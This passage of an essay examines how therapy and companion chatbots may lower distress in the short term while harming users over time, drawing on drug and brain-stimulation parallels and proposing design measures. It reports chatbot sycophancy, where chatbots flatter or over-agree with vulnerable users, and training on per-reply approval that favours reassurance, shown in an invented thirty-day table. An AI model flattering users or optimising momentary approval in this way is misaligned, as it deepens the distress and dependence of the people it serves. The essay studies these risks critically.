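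Some evidence supports the early steps of this process. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which flattering systems made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts. They also cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from the chats of users who had bad experiences. Over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed too readily. Because the researchers chose users who had come to harm, the analysis can't show how common such harm is. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that lists 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but concludes that the frequency and effects of sycophancy remain unclear. Nobody appears to have followed users long enough to see whether their emotional responses change as the example supposes.

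*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares social media posts by people who used AI companions with posts by three other groups. Expressions of loneliness rose among companion users relative to all three groups, apparently because they fell in those groups and hardly changed among the users. People chose for themselves whether to use companions, so the users' loneliness may already have been following a different trend.

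Ifländer and colleagues also explain why the usual training methods could miss a gradual harm. Raters judge single replies and tend to reward warmth and agreement, so they can't see what hundreds of replies do to someone. Suppose a person whose usual distress starts at 6 out of 10 talks to a chatbot every evening. If the chatbot reassures her, her distress falls by 3 points for the night, but her usual level rises by 0.1 a day. If it encourages her to face what she is avoiding, her distress falls by only 1 point for the night, but her usual level also falls by 0.1 a day.

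| | Before chatting, day 0 | After chatting, day 0 | Before chatting, day 30 | After chatting, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring chatbot | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Encouraging chatbot | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could be misled. The reassuring chatbot produces the larger improvement every evening, so a company that trained on the change within each conversation would prefer it, even though the person using it ends the month far more distressed. Something like this can happen to people with OCD who keep asking others whether the stove is off. Each answer calms them briefly but tends to keep the compulsion going, so therapists usually try to reduce such reassurance.

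### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Therapy chatbots have some of the same problems as antidepressants. Researchers judge both mainly on short symptom scales. A chatbot can lower distress by distracting people from their problems or giving people an excuse not to deal with them, much as a drug can lower it by dulling feeling. Either treatment may also change the person whose approval we rely on to judge it.

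But a chatbot acts through what it says, and the user can disagree with it, whereas an SSRI acts on the brain whatever the patient thinks. Conversations also leave a record, so a user or researcher can reread a month of chats and find where the flattery began. A doctor has no such record of when a patient on sertraline went numb. A user can also tell a chatbot that she is at a funeral, so the funeral objection to closed-loop implants applies less to a well-designed chatbot.

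A chatbot also adapts to each person far more closely than a drug does. A doctor might change a dose every few weeks, but a chatbot can adjust to what its user likes with every reply. That can make it more helpful, but also much better at telling people what they want to hear. Its maker can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI's quick withdrawal shows the advantage of this, but sudden changes can also hurt people. Ifländer and colleagues cite an experiment based on a policy change at the companion app Replika, after which users described mourning the version they had lost.

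The biggest difference between antidepressants and chatbots is supervision. Doctors prescribe antidepressants up to a maximum dose, and the drugs have usually passed two randomized trials, whereas anyone can tell a general chatbot about their despair without a prescription. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) analyses conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users. Of these users, 195 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. All 766 came from an online research panel, so the share among all ChatGPT users may differ, but many people with substantial symptoms are already using it.

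Current laws only partly address AI systems built to make people feel better. Ifländer and colleagues report that Chinese rules on humanlike AI services require emotional boundaries and measures against overdependence. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions emotions only where systems infer them from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Many laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, but disclosure may have little effect, because people can become attached to something they know is software.

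### Design lessons and their costs

The clinical cases suggest several ways to make such systems safer, though nobody has tested whether lessons from drugs and electrodes apply to software. All of these measures have drawbacks, and the most serious is that a cautious system may leave people in distress it could have relieved. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of people with mental health problems of clinical severity never seek professional help.

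**Chatbot companies should measure pleasant feeling and responsiveness separately from distress.** The imipramine trial could detect patients' returning enjoyment because patients recorded their moods through the day. A company could ask a sample of users to do the same for a week before they start using its chatbot and again after two months. If their mood had become less bad on average but no longer rose when they saw friends, the chatbot might be dulling their feelings. Frequent questions are tiresome, though, and the people who feel worst may be the first to stop answering. The company could also misuse such intimate data. And if it trained the chatbot to improve these measures, they could become as unreliable as any other target, so it should keep at least some of them out of training.

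**AI systems shouldn't try to remove every rise in distress.** The difficult period under subcallosal cingulate stimulation suggests that more distress can be part of recovery. A man who starts dating again after years of isolation will probably be hurt at some point. A chatbot that aims to cheer him up that evening might encourage him to stay at home, when it would do better to listen and see how the next few weeks go. The risk of waiting is that he is relapsing and needs help now, as one patient in Alagapan's study did.

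These systems therefore need a separate rule that brings in a person at once when there are signs of danger. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns among 106 users. At that rate, staff would have to step in about 140,000 times for a million equally ill users over a similar period. Therabot's own researchers at Dartmouth warn that generative AI can be dangerous to people in crisis without clinicians' oversight, though a company may be tempted to leave these cases to the software.

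**Companies could ask people again later, and after a break.** One of the Oxford interviewees only realized how much she had "skated over" when she came off her tablets. A thumbs up records what someone thinks within seconds of reading a reply. A company could ask users a month later whether advice had turned out well, and invite some of them to take two weeks off, then say whether they want to come back. The break reminders OpenAI introduced in August 2025 appear during long sessions, and a pause of a few minutes is too short for this purpose. But someone who relies on a chatbot may feel much worse without it, and their answer after two weeks could reflect loneliness more than clear judgment. Breaks should therefore be voluntary, and a company shouldn't suggest one to a user in crisis. Researchers would also have to contact people who had quit, since those still using the chatbot are more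 likely to approve of it.

**Letting users set the aims.** Demyttenaere's team found that depressed patients rated enjoyment and meaning as more important to being cured than their doctors did. A chatbot could ask at the start what a person hopes to get back and which feelings she would hate to lose, then show her the answers some months later. If she says she wants to have dinner with her sister without dreading it, the system has a better target than her mood after each chat. But people can choose harmful aims. The Therabot trial included people at high risk of eating disorders, some of whom might well have asked for help losing weight. A severely depressed person may ask only to feel nothing. The system would have to question some aims and refuse others, so its designers can't leave all the value judgments to users.

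**Designers should cap the strength of the intervention.** The patient in San Francisco stayed well although a daily cap limited her stimulation. A dose of conversation is harder to define. Participants in the Therabot trial sent 260 messages on average, but one sent 1,557, and we can't tell from the number alone whether that person was recovering or becoming dependent. A strict daily limit could also cut someone off in the middle of the night, when nobody else is awake to talk to.

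A company could instead limit what the chatbot does unprompted, such as sending notifications, rewarding daily use with streaks, or declaring affection. Users could still write to it whenever they needed to. But Therabot prompted its users every day during the four weeks of treatment, and that may be part of why it helped. A person too depressed to start a conversation might never open an app that doesn't prompt her.
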